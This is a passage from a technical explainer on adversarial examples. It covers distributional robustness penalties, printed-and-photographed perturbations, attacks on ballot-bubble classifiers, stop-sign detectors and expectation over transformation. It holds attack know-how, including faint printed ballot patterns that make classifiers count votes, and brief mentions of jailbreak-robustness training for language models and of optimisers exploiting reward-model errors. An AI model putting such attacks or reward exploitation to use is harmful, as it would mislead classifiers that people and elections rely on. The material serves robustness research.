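| 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

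All three bounds are valid, and the penalty of 5 gives the true worst case. At that penalty, the attacker chooses to use exactly the permitted budget. At a penalty of 3 or less, the gain grows without limit, so the bound is infinite.

### Why a high price makes the attack easy to solve

The threshold of 3 in this example comes from curvature. The loss has a second derivative of 6, and the penalty γd² has a second derivative of 2γ. When γ exceeds 3, the penalty curves more sharply than the loss, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak.

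Sinha and colleagues use the same argument for images. They assume that the loss is smooth, so its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the cost has a curvature of at least 1 in every direction. If γ exceeds L, the surrogate's inner problem is strongly concave, so it has one maximum and gradient ascent from the clean image converges to it quickly.

For each training image, the defender runs this ascent and then updates the weights using the perturbed image. Having a single maximum also prevents ties between worst perturbations, which can send ordinary adversarial training in the wrong direction. Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the usual rate for non-convex problems. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

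The guarantee requires a smooth network and a distance penalty that curves in every direction. ReLU networks do not meet the first condition because their gradient jumps at each corner, and no finite penalty weight can outweigh that jump. Sinha and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with ELUs, which are smooth. The squared L-infinity norm does not meet the second condition. If an attacker has already moved one pixel by 5, moving another by up to 5 adds no penalty. The researchers offer only a heuristic for this penalty, so their convergence guarantee does not cover the norm that Kurakin and most later researchers use.

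The choice of cost is otherwise flexible. For example, an infinite cost for changes outside a small region of an image describes an attacker who can alter only that region.

### The certificate

For any limit ρ, the trained network's average loss under the worst permitted distribution is at most γρ plus the average surrogate on the training images, plus an error term because those images are only a sample. Without the error term, the bound is exact when ρ equals the average squared change the attacker chooses under the penalty γ. In the one-pixel example, the attacker chooses a squared change of 4 when γ is 4. The bound at ρ = 4 is therefore 4 × 4 + 4 = 20, which is also the true worst case.

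The error term shrinks as the training set grows, but it also depends on the network's complexity. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted their certificates.

They also give a version for a fixed set of n test images, which needs no error term:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$$

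P̂ is the distribution that gives each test image equal weight. The left side is the average worst-case loss in an L2 ball around each image, with radius √ρ because the cost is the squared distance. The middle is the distributional worst case, and the right side is a bound that the defender can compute. A distributional certificate therefore also bounds the average loss under an epsilon-ball attack.

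However, this guarantee covers only the average cross-entropy. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a certified average of 0.1 means that an attacker can fool the network on at most about 14% of images. Unlike a certificate for a single image, the guarantee does not establish which images are safe.

### The MNIST comparison

Sinha and colleagues trained the same smooth network on MNIST in five ways: on clean digits, with the fast method, with its iterated version, with PGD, and with their own penalty. For the iterated method they cite Kurakin's companion paper, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", not the paper on physical-world attacks. In the main comparison, all the adversarial methods used L2 perturbations. To make the budgets comparable, they first trained with the penalty, measured the root mean square perturbation it produced, and used that as epsilon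 for the other three adversarial methods.

Every network classified at least 99% of clean digits correctly. Under PGD attacks with L2 or L-infinity limits, all four adversarially trained networks were more robust than the ordinary one, and the penalty-trained network was the most robust. Its loss also changed least around each test digit, and when an attack was strong enough to fool it, the altered digit tended to look like the class the network predicted.

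The advantage disappeared at larger budgets. At the original penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training digits. When the researchers halved the penalty to train against stronger attacks, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the digits, and the methods performed more alike.

Sinha and colleagues also compared the penalty with the other methods trained on L-infinity perturbations. With a small training budget, the results were about equal. With a large budget, the penalty-trained network did better on clean digits and against imperceptible attacks, but worse than the others against strong attacks, especially L-infinity ones. They describe their method at large budgets as one more heuristic. The experiment supports the penalty for small perturbations of simple images, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to work beyond them.

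The same framework can also prepare a system for changes that no attacker makes. In a standard simulation, a learning agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. Training with penalised changes to the simulated state raised the average balancing time from 150 to 334 steps with a pole twice as heavy, and from 190 to 399 steps with gravity five times as strong.

### Training against an average budget

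Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a fixed penalty weight suits some distance budget, but is not guaranteed to be close to the best weight for the budget the defender cares about. They instead fix the budget and approximate the worst-case distribution within it.

Their approximation extends the fast method. For a small W₂ budget of δ, with L-infinity distance between images, the average loss rises by about

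$$\delta\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert_1^2\big]}$$

where g is the loss gradient for each image. An epsilon-ball attacker gets δ times the plain average of ‖g‖₁. Suppose two images have gradients with L1 norms of 1 and 7, and δ is 8 grey levels. The root mean square of the norms is 5 and the average is 4, so the estimated increases are 40 and 32. The W₂ attacker gets the larger one by changing the first image by 1.6 levels and the second by 11.2. Every pixel still moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in the fast method, but the step size now varies from image to image.

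Cross-entropy is a poor objective for such an attacker because it can keep rising on images the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues use a loss that is flat for those images, which leaves the budget for images the network still classifies correctly.

They took five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all of which had already undergone adversarial training, and trained each for up to 20 more passes through the data against W₂ attacks. These are the best results from the settings they tried, with both budgets at 8/255:

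| Network's original training data | Epsilon-ball accuracy, before and after | W₂ accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019) | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra real images (2020) | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images (2023, first network) | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million synthetic images (2023, second network) | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

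Before the extra training, giving the attacker an average budget instead of a fixed one lowered each network's accuracy by 14 to 18 points. Networks built for the epsilon-ball are much weaker against an attacker who can spread the same budget unevenly. The extra training recovered 1 to 10 of those points but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 3.6 points. The three networks with extra training data also lost some of their epsilon-ball robustness, perhaps because the fine-tuning used only CIFAR-10. The accuracies come from 20-step attacks, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack might lower them.

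An average budget also complicates training, because the right step for one image depends on the gradients of all the others, which change with every weight update. Bai and colleagues estimated these gradients from a random 10% of the training set before each update.

### Why a hard edge causes statistical trouble

Kim and Kwon studied how well a sample of data predicts the adversarial risk, the error rate under the worst attack. They found that with the hard epsilon limit, moving the data slightly can change this risk abruptly.

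In their example, three equally common classes each consist of one point in the plane, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves, and epsilon is 1. The attacker can move all three points to (0, 0), where even the best classifier can only guess, so it is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point starts even slightly further left, it can't reach any point that either of the others can reach. The classifier then always gets the third class right and guesses between the other two, so the error rate drops to one third, however small the shift.

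A smooth cost avoids this. Kim and Kwon suggest (d/ε)ᵖ, which approaches the hard limit as p grows:

| Distance moved | Cost, p = 2 | Cost, p = 10 | Cost, p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 ε | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 1.1 ε | 1.21 | 2.59 | 13,781 |

For a class of smooth costs that includes this one, they prove a central limit theorem showing that, with enough data, the adversarial risk computed from a sample follows a bell curve around its own average. That average may still differ from the true risk. A second theorem removes the difference, but only for data blurred with random noise. Both theorems assume that a related optimisation problem has a unique solution, which they prove only for two classes, with some exceptions.

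They also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to a sample performs than the best possible one. With n examples in d dimensions, the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) when d is 3 or more. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, halving that bound would take about 10^925 times as much data. Real images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and another version of the bound uses this smaller number. Even at 20 dimensions, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data. The theory also assumes that the defender can choose any classifier, not just those that a particular neural network can represent, so it is of little use for predicting how a trained network will behave.

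A smooth penalty can also help with computation. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) estimates the lowest adversarial risk any classifier could achieve on a dataset by searching for groups of images from different classes that an attacker could make identical. Replacing the hard limit with a W₂ penalty let Penka use duality to judge which new groups were worth adding.

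### Wasserstein distance between two images

Wong and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance between two single images, with brightness in place of probability. They still limit the attacker separately on each image, as the epsilon-ball does, and change only the definition of distance.

They scale each image so that its total brightness is 1. Moving a tenth of the brightness by one pixel is then a distance of 0.1. Within that distance, their attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A network trained to be provably robust to L-infinity perturbations fell only from 66% to 61%, so some of its robustness carried over to the new attack. A network adversarially trained against the new attack had 76% accuracy under attack and 80.7% on clean images.

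Moving a whole digit on a black background by one pixel gives a distance of 1, which is ten times the limit. The attacker can therefore shift only part of the picture, or shift all of it by less than a pixel.

Clipping can't return an image to a Wasserstein ball, and even measuring the distance between two images requires solving an optimisation problem with a variable for every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues developed a faster, approximate projection that always ends inside the ball, though not always at the nearest point. They found that existing certification methods gave no useful bounds for Wasserstein balls.

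Some physical attacks penalise a distance averaged over many camera views of one object, which is not a distance between data distributions either.

### Kullback–Leibler penalties

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=\sum_{x}Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence is one of a family called f-divergences, none of which accounts for how far apart two outcomes are. If an attacker brightens every image in a dataset by one grey level, the Wasserstein distance W∞ is 1, but the KL divergence is infinite if none of the altered images was in the original dataset. A KL limit around a set of training examples therefore lets an attacker change how often each example appears, but not the examples themselves.

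In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) put more weight on difficult examples during training. A separate attack first perturbs the model's internal representation of each harmful prompt. Their method, WARDEN, then trains the model on these examples using the weights that give the highest average loss within a KL limit. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/temperature). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and 55% at a temperature of 10.

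On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to one existing training method cut the average success rate of attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack tested, but the model's score on harmless requests fell to 65%. The robustness tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each request changes an attack's measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

KL penalties are also common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The KL penalty reduces the reward as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of the original model. Commentators have compared this with adversarial examples because in both cases an optimiser exploits the errors of an imperfect model while staying close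 to a trusted starting point, either a clean image or the original language model.

The comparison has a limit, because KL divergence bounds only an average. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer with a probability of one in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The divergence is

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\;\approx\;0.092-0.010\;=\;0.082\ \text{nats}$$

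A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The bad answer has become 10,000 times as likely, but it contributes little to the average because it is still rare. A closer counterpart of the epsilon-ball would limit the probability ratio for each answer separately. If each answer could become at most twice as likely, the bad answer's probability could not rise above two in a million.

A penalty may not prevent the increase either. If the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer 10 points above all others, and the penalty is one point per nat, maximizing the score minus the penalty raises that answer's probability to about 2%.

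### The forms compared

| Form | What it controls | What it can guarantee | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-ball, or W∞ limit | The largest change to any input | With a certificate, an unchanged answer for a particular image | The exact worst case is NP-hard to find for ReLU networks, and the risk can jump when the data barely move |
| W₂ limit | The root mean square change over the whole dataset | A bound on average loss that also covers the epsilon-ball of the same radius | A few inputs may change a lot, and the best attack on one image depends on all the others |
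| Wasserstein penalty | The price of each unit of change | For smooth networks and a high enough price, a solvable attack and a certificate for average loss | No radius set in advance, and only a heuristic when the price is low |
| Wasserstein distance between images | How much brightness moves within each image, and how far | No useful certificate in Wong and colleagues' tests | Slow, approximate projection |
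| KL or other f-divergence limit | Average change in the probabilities of existing outcomes | A bound on average loss when the same examples appear in different proportions | No protection against altered inputs, and rare outcomes can become far more likely |

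## What printing and photographing do to a bounded perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether their bounded perturbations survive photography. They printed clean and adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and classified the cropped photographs with the same Inception v3 network. They call this sequence the photo transformation. With the fast method at an epsilon of 16, the network misclassified nearly two thirds of the photographed adversarial images and a fifth of the photographed clean ones.

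### Printer, phone and crop

The team saved every image in a lossless format, placed several pairs of clean and adversarial versions on each page, and printed the pages on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. Each page had a QR code in every corner, which let software identify the batch, correct the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. If the software missed any code, the team discarded the whole photograph, which usually eliminated 3% to 6% of the images.

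They took the photographs in normal indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page. They deliberately left lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled, so that small variations could spoil any perturbation that depended on exact pixel values, but they did not seek out extreme conditions.

Each combination of attack and epsilon used 102 images, and the team ran every combination in two versions. In the average case, they picked the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial, giving its answer a probability above 0.8 both times. The true class also had to be missing from the network's five most probable classes for the adversarial image. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who tries many images on a copy of the model and prints only the most convincing successes.

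### The destruction rate

To measure how many adversarial images stop working, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let C(X) be 1 if the classifier gives image X its true class and 0 if it does not, and let T be the transformation. For n images,

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k)\,\big(1-C(X^k_{adv})\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv})\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k)\,\big(1-C(X^k_{adv})\big)}$$

The destruction rate is the fraction of images on which the attack worked digitally that the classifier gets right again after the transformation. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 clean images, and the attack makes it wrong on 50 of those 80. If it is right about 10 of those 50 after printing and photographing, the destruction rate is 10/50, or 20%. The 20 images it never recognised and the 30 on which the attack failed do not count.

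By this definition, an adversarial image survives if its photograph gets any wrong label. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, points out that the paper doesn't report whether the photographs kept the same wrong label as the files, which an attacker who wants one particular mistake would need to know.

### Results at an epsilon of 16

The accuracies in this table are top-1 figures for the average case:

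| Method | Clean file | Adversarial file | Photo of clean | Photo of adversarial | Destruction rate, average | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing reverses the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method is by far the strongest on image files, where the network classifies only 1% correctly, but the weakest on photographs, where the network classifies 60% correctly. The network's accuracy against the fast method is about the same in both settings. Photographing undid an eighth of that method's successes, but the network also misclassified photographs of some images it had classified correctly as files.

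Some of the errors on photographs have nothing to do with the attack. The network also got about 20% of the photographed clean images wrong in the fast-method test and 29% in the least-likely-class test. The fairer measure of an attack is therefore the gap between photographs of clean images and photographs of adversarial ones:

| Method | Accuracy lost to the attack, files | Accuracy lost to the attack, photos | Share of the effect that remains |
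|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 49.0 points | 43.4 points | 89% |
| Basic iterative | 53.0 points | 23.9 points | 45% |
| Least-likely-class | 78.4 points | 11.1 points | 14% |

The destruction rate counts an adversarial image as having survived even if the network would also have misclassified a photograph of the clean version. In the prefiltered test of the fast method, 94.9% of the adversarial images survived, but the network also misclassified 18.2% of the photographed clean images.

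Later work suggests that the correction can matter even more on other networks. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, photographed 10-centimetre prints with an iPhone 14 from 10 centimetres away. Accuracy on clean images fell by 10 to 16 percentage points on all 12 networks. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 76% to 60%.

The size of the ball also matters. These are the average-case destruction rates at each epsilon:

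| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

At an epsilon of 2, most of the adversarial images that had fooled the classifier no longer did so after being photographed, whichever method produced them. Raising epsilon helped the fast method the most. With the least-likely-class method, never much more than a quarter of the successful images still worked after being photographed.

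### Why the stronger digital attack survives worse

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. An iterative attack keeps adjusting pixels in response to one another, so its effect can depend on a fine pattern of raised and lowered values.

Printers and cameras blur fine patterns. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers its neighbour by 16. If the camera averages the two, the changes cancel, whereas raising both would leave the average 16 levels higher. The team did not measure how much of each perturbation was fine detail of this kind, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits their transfer tests, in which the three methods ranked in the same order.

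Kurakin and colleagues were surprised to find that confident digital errors did not always survive photographing better than average ones. In the prefiltered case, which used confident errors, destruction rates were lower than in the average case for the fast method but higher for the two iterative methods. The network misclassified 40% of the photographed basic iterative images in the prefiltered case, compared with 51% in the average case. The researchers concluded that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes that do not survive a photograph.

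The choice of pictures may explain part of this. The filter also required the network to be confident about the clean image, which favours pictures that are easy to recognise. In the basic iterative test, the network correctly classified 93.3% of the prefiltered clean photographs and 72.9% of the random ones. When photographing weakens the perturbation, an easy picture is more likely to return to its true class. The filter selected for both fragile perturbations and easy pictures, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

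### Brightness, blur, noise and compression

Photographing an image changes many things at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also used a computer to apply one change at a time. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet validation images at an epsilon of 16, then varied brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or JPEG quality.

Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, with destruction rates below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. This makes sense because brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, which preserves the differences between neighbours, and changing the contrast only scales those differences. Blur, noise and compression disrupt the pattern of differences, and their destruction rates reached 80% to 90% for the iterative methods. No change destroyed every adversarial image, and the fast method's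 images were again the most durable.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) kept the JPEG quality at 75 and varied epsilon. They used the fast method to attack OverFeat, an older ImageNet network with 58% accuracy on clean images.

| Epsilon | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
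| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid most of the damage at an epsilon of 1 and little of it at 10. To test whether any disturbance of the same strength would help, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that compression had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. At an epsilon of 1, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy from 23% without compression to 7%, so compression helps because of where it changes the image.

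### A phone app the attacker had not seen

In all of these tests, the attacker had full access to the network. In a later version of their paper, Kurakin and colleagues added a black-box demonstration with the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that classifies images from the camera. They made adversarial images with their own Inception network, printed them and held the phone up to the prints.

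The app recognised a print of a clean photograph of a washing machine as a washer, but misclassified prints of the same photograph with perturbations of 4 and 8 levels. The team tried several images and saw the app's answer change from right to wrong. The demonstration shows that a bounded perturbation can survive a printer, a camera and a change of network all at once. The team did not report a success rate and may have chosen prints that worked well, so we can't tell from this demonstration how often that happens.

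### How far the experiment reaches

The samples are small. The fast method's destruction rate of 12.5% corresponds to about 6 of 48 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 25%. At an epsilon of 16, the rates for the three methods differ enough that their order is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between other entries could be.

The viewing conditions were also easy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the printed images seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same destruction rate metric and found that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks. Kurakin's group also tested only one network, one printer and one phone, so the figures do not show how much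 each contributed.

The team optimised every image as a digital file, making no allowance for the camera. They describe their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by modelling the camera, as later attacks do.

Photographs of the same scene also differ by far more than these epsilons. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. Consecutive pictures differed in 78% of their pixels on average, and the L-infinity distance between them averaged about 75, ranging from 33 to 125. A tiny movement at one sharp edge could account for much of that distance. But two photographs of the same untouched object can easily lie outside each other's 16-level ball, and a certificate for the ball around a clean file does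 not cover a photograph of its print.

The same team printed digital patterns on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, photographed the prints, and compared the photographs with the original patterns. On average, 99.3% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference was 221 levels out of 255. A perturbation of 16 levels has to remain effective despite a much larger change that the attacker did not choose.

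### A small repeat with newer equipment

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 classifier, a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. They used only six images. The network got five of the six clean images right, both as files and as photographs. The table gives the number it got right under each attack:

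| Epsilon | Fast method, file | Fast method, photo | 12-step PGD, file | 12-step PGD, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

PGD fooled the classifier with all six image files at every epsilon, but two or three of the images failed each time after being printed and photographed. At an epsilon of 16, every fast-method image that fooled the classifier as a file also fooled it as a photograph. This is consistent with the original experiment, where the accuracy figures for the fast method were almost identical on files and photographs. Six images are too few to compare the two attacks on photographs.

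Xu and colleagues then printed and photographed the images after every step of the attack, and used the network's loss on the photograph to guide the next step. PGD now fooled the network on all six photographs at an epsilon of 4. The 4-level ball around each image therefore contained a perturbation that survived printing, but the purely digital attack had not found it.

### Printed ballots

The largest recent tests come from research on elections. Most US voters mark paper ballots by filling in bubbles, and a classifier could decide whether each bubble is filled. A compromised print shop could add a pattern to a blank bubble that is too faint for the voter to notice but makes the classifier count it as a vote.

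Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed such bubbles on a laser printer and scanned them. Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, called dithering, so the scanned bubbles came out darker and noisier than the originals. Accuracy on clean images fell from over 99% to under 90%. The team then trained another network to remove the printing noise before classification.

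They attacked 500 blank bubbles on each of six classifiers. At an L-infinity limit of 16/255, which they judged unnoticeable on paper, the attack fooled all six classifiers on every digital image. After printing and scanning, the results varied enormously:

| Classifier | Accuracy on files, 16/255 | Accuracy on scans, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 0% | 13.6% |
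| Twins, a transformer | 0% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | 0% | 100% |

The attack's success on digital files poorly predicted its success on printed and scanned images. A limit of 4/255 was enough to fool Twins on almost every file, but even at 64/255 Twins classified 83.6% of the scans correctly. The attack did not account for the noise-removing network, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

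Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, extended the work to six attacks on four classifiers, and printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial bubbles. Six election security experts reviewed printed examples and voted on the largest perturbation of each type that would pass unnoticed. Half of the bubbles in each test were blank and half filled, so an accuracy of 50% usually means that the attack turned every blank bubble into a vote and left the filled ones alone. The figures show accuracy on files and then on scans:

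| Classifier | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 50.0% → 60.3% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 49.9% → 50.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 94.6% | 50.0% → 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 98.9% | 0% → 97.1% |

After printing, an L-infinity attack that had worked on every file failed completely against VGG-16 and ResNet-20 but was barely weakened against the SVM and CaiT. The difference is striking because all four classifiers shared the same printer, scanner and noise-removal method. The success rates cannot be applied to photographs of everyday objects, because the images were tiny, greyscale and from only two classes, and a flatbed-like view of the page distorts them less than a hand-held phone would.

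Kamal and colleagues found that the attacks that worked best on paper were not those whose perturbations the printer reproduced most faithfully. Single-pixel perturbations were reproduced with the smallest average error but had almost no effect on any classifier. L1 perturbations were reproduced less accurately but did the most damage to three of the four classifiers. A tester who relied on digital results would have chosen an L-infinity or L2 attack against VGG-16, since both fooled it on every file. On paper, only the L1 attack of the three caused many errors, with 29% of the bubbles misread.

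## Optimising an adversarial example over many views

Kurakin's group photographed their prints from directly in front, but a camera on a car or a robot sees an object from many distances and angles. In July 2017, one group showed that printed adversarial stop signs made with standard attacks mostly stopped working as the camera moved. Another group replied within days by optimising an image to work from many views at once, a method now called expectation over transformation (EOT).

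### Stop signs at two distances

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, researchers at the University of Illinois attacked YOLO, an object detector. A detector finds the objects in a scene and draws a box around each, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture one label. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the pictures with the fast method, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS, a penalty-based attack with no epsilon limit. To give the attacker an advantage, they set epsilon at 51 for the first two methods, more than three times the largest value in most of Kurakin's experiments.

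They printed 100 cropped signs on A4 paper in clean and altered versions and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a car several metres away. The table gives the share of prints that YOLO detected as stop signs:

| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
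| Basic iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but made no real difference at 1.5 metres. The researchers say this is because the camera can't resolve the fine pattern from further away. But YOLO also missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for the attacks to prevent.

An attack can also get stronger with distance. The team altered 30 more signs to fool a traffic sign classifier and also tested the prints on YOLO. Prints made with the fast method lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Their perturbations were coarser, so they were easier to see from a distance. The researchers concluded that a perturbation works best at one particular distance.

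They then attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest, so a car that relied on the majority of recent frames would still have stopped. The team acknowledged that their attack on YOLO may have been weak, because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to recognising the sign. They left open whether anyone could make an example that works from most views, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

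Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that standard examples are fragile. He altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 classified it as a desktop computer, but when he enlarged the picture by 0.2%, the network classified it as a tabby cat again. On a picture 299 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the outermost pixels by about 0.3 pixels. He then optimised the picture against randomly resized copies of itself, and later against copies that were also rotated, shifted and noisy. The result fooled the network across the whole range of changes. This answered the Illinois team's question for a classifier on digital images, but not for a detector on a printed sign.

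In October 2017, the Illinois team (Lu, Sibai and colleagues) argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, but a detector has to find the sign itself and places its box imprecisely. The adversarial pattern must therefore work wherever the box falls, as well as at every scale and angle and in any light.

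*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), by the same group, presented stop signs that fooled the Faster R-CNN detector across varied views. The same attacks also worked on YOLO. They needed large perturbations to work from many views, and very large ones to work on physical signs. The original objection therefore still applied to small perturbations fitted to one view.

### How expectation over transformation works

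*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) set out the method in full and extended it to solid objects. A transformation, or view, turns what the attacker makes into what the classifier receives. For a flat picture, a view might rotate, resize and brighten it. For a solid object, the attacker designs a texture, the pattern of colours on its surface, and each view is a computer-generated picture of the object from one position.

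The attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of views at random from a distribution chosen in advance, such as every rotation of the object at a range of camera distances.
2. Run the classifier on each view and compute how a change to each texture value would affect the target class's log-probability.
3. Average these gradients over the batch.
4. Move the texture in the direction that raises the average, and clip its values to the valid range.

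For solid objects, each batch had 40 views. Because rendering new positions is slow, up to 32 views came from the previous batch and at least 8 were new.

Let V be the distribution of views, v one view drawn from it, and t the target class. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[\log P(t\mid v(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[d\big(v(x'),\,v(x)\big)\big]\le\epsilon$$

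If the only view is the unchanged image, this is an ordinary targeted attack inside an epsilon-ball.

### Distance measured at the camera

The limit in this problem is hard to enforce directly, because clipping cannot find the nearest texture whose average distance over thousands of views is at most epsilon. Athalye and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\log P(t\mid v(x'))-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(v(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(v(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

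LAB is a colour space with one value for lightness, one for green against red, and one for blue against yellow. It is designed so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalises visible changes. The attacker estimates both terms of the objective from the same batch of views. The only remaining clipping keeps the colours valid.

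The distance is now measured between the altered object and the clean one in the same view, rather than against the original file. Changes unrelated to the attack, such as lighting, therefore affect both images. If dim light halves every pixel value, a perturbation of 16 levels on the texture becomes 8 levels in the camera image.

Averaging the distance over views also loosens the limit. Suppose one part of a texture is visible in only one view out of ten, and recolouring it adds a distance of 20 in that view. The average distance is then 2, so a limit of 2 allows the change. A certificate for a small ball around each clean view would not cover the recoloured view. Many of the finished examples look the same as the originals, but others have visible markings.

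### Two views with conflicting gradients

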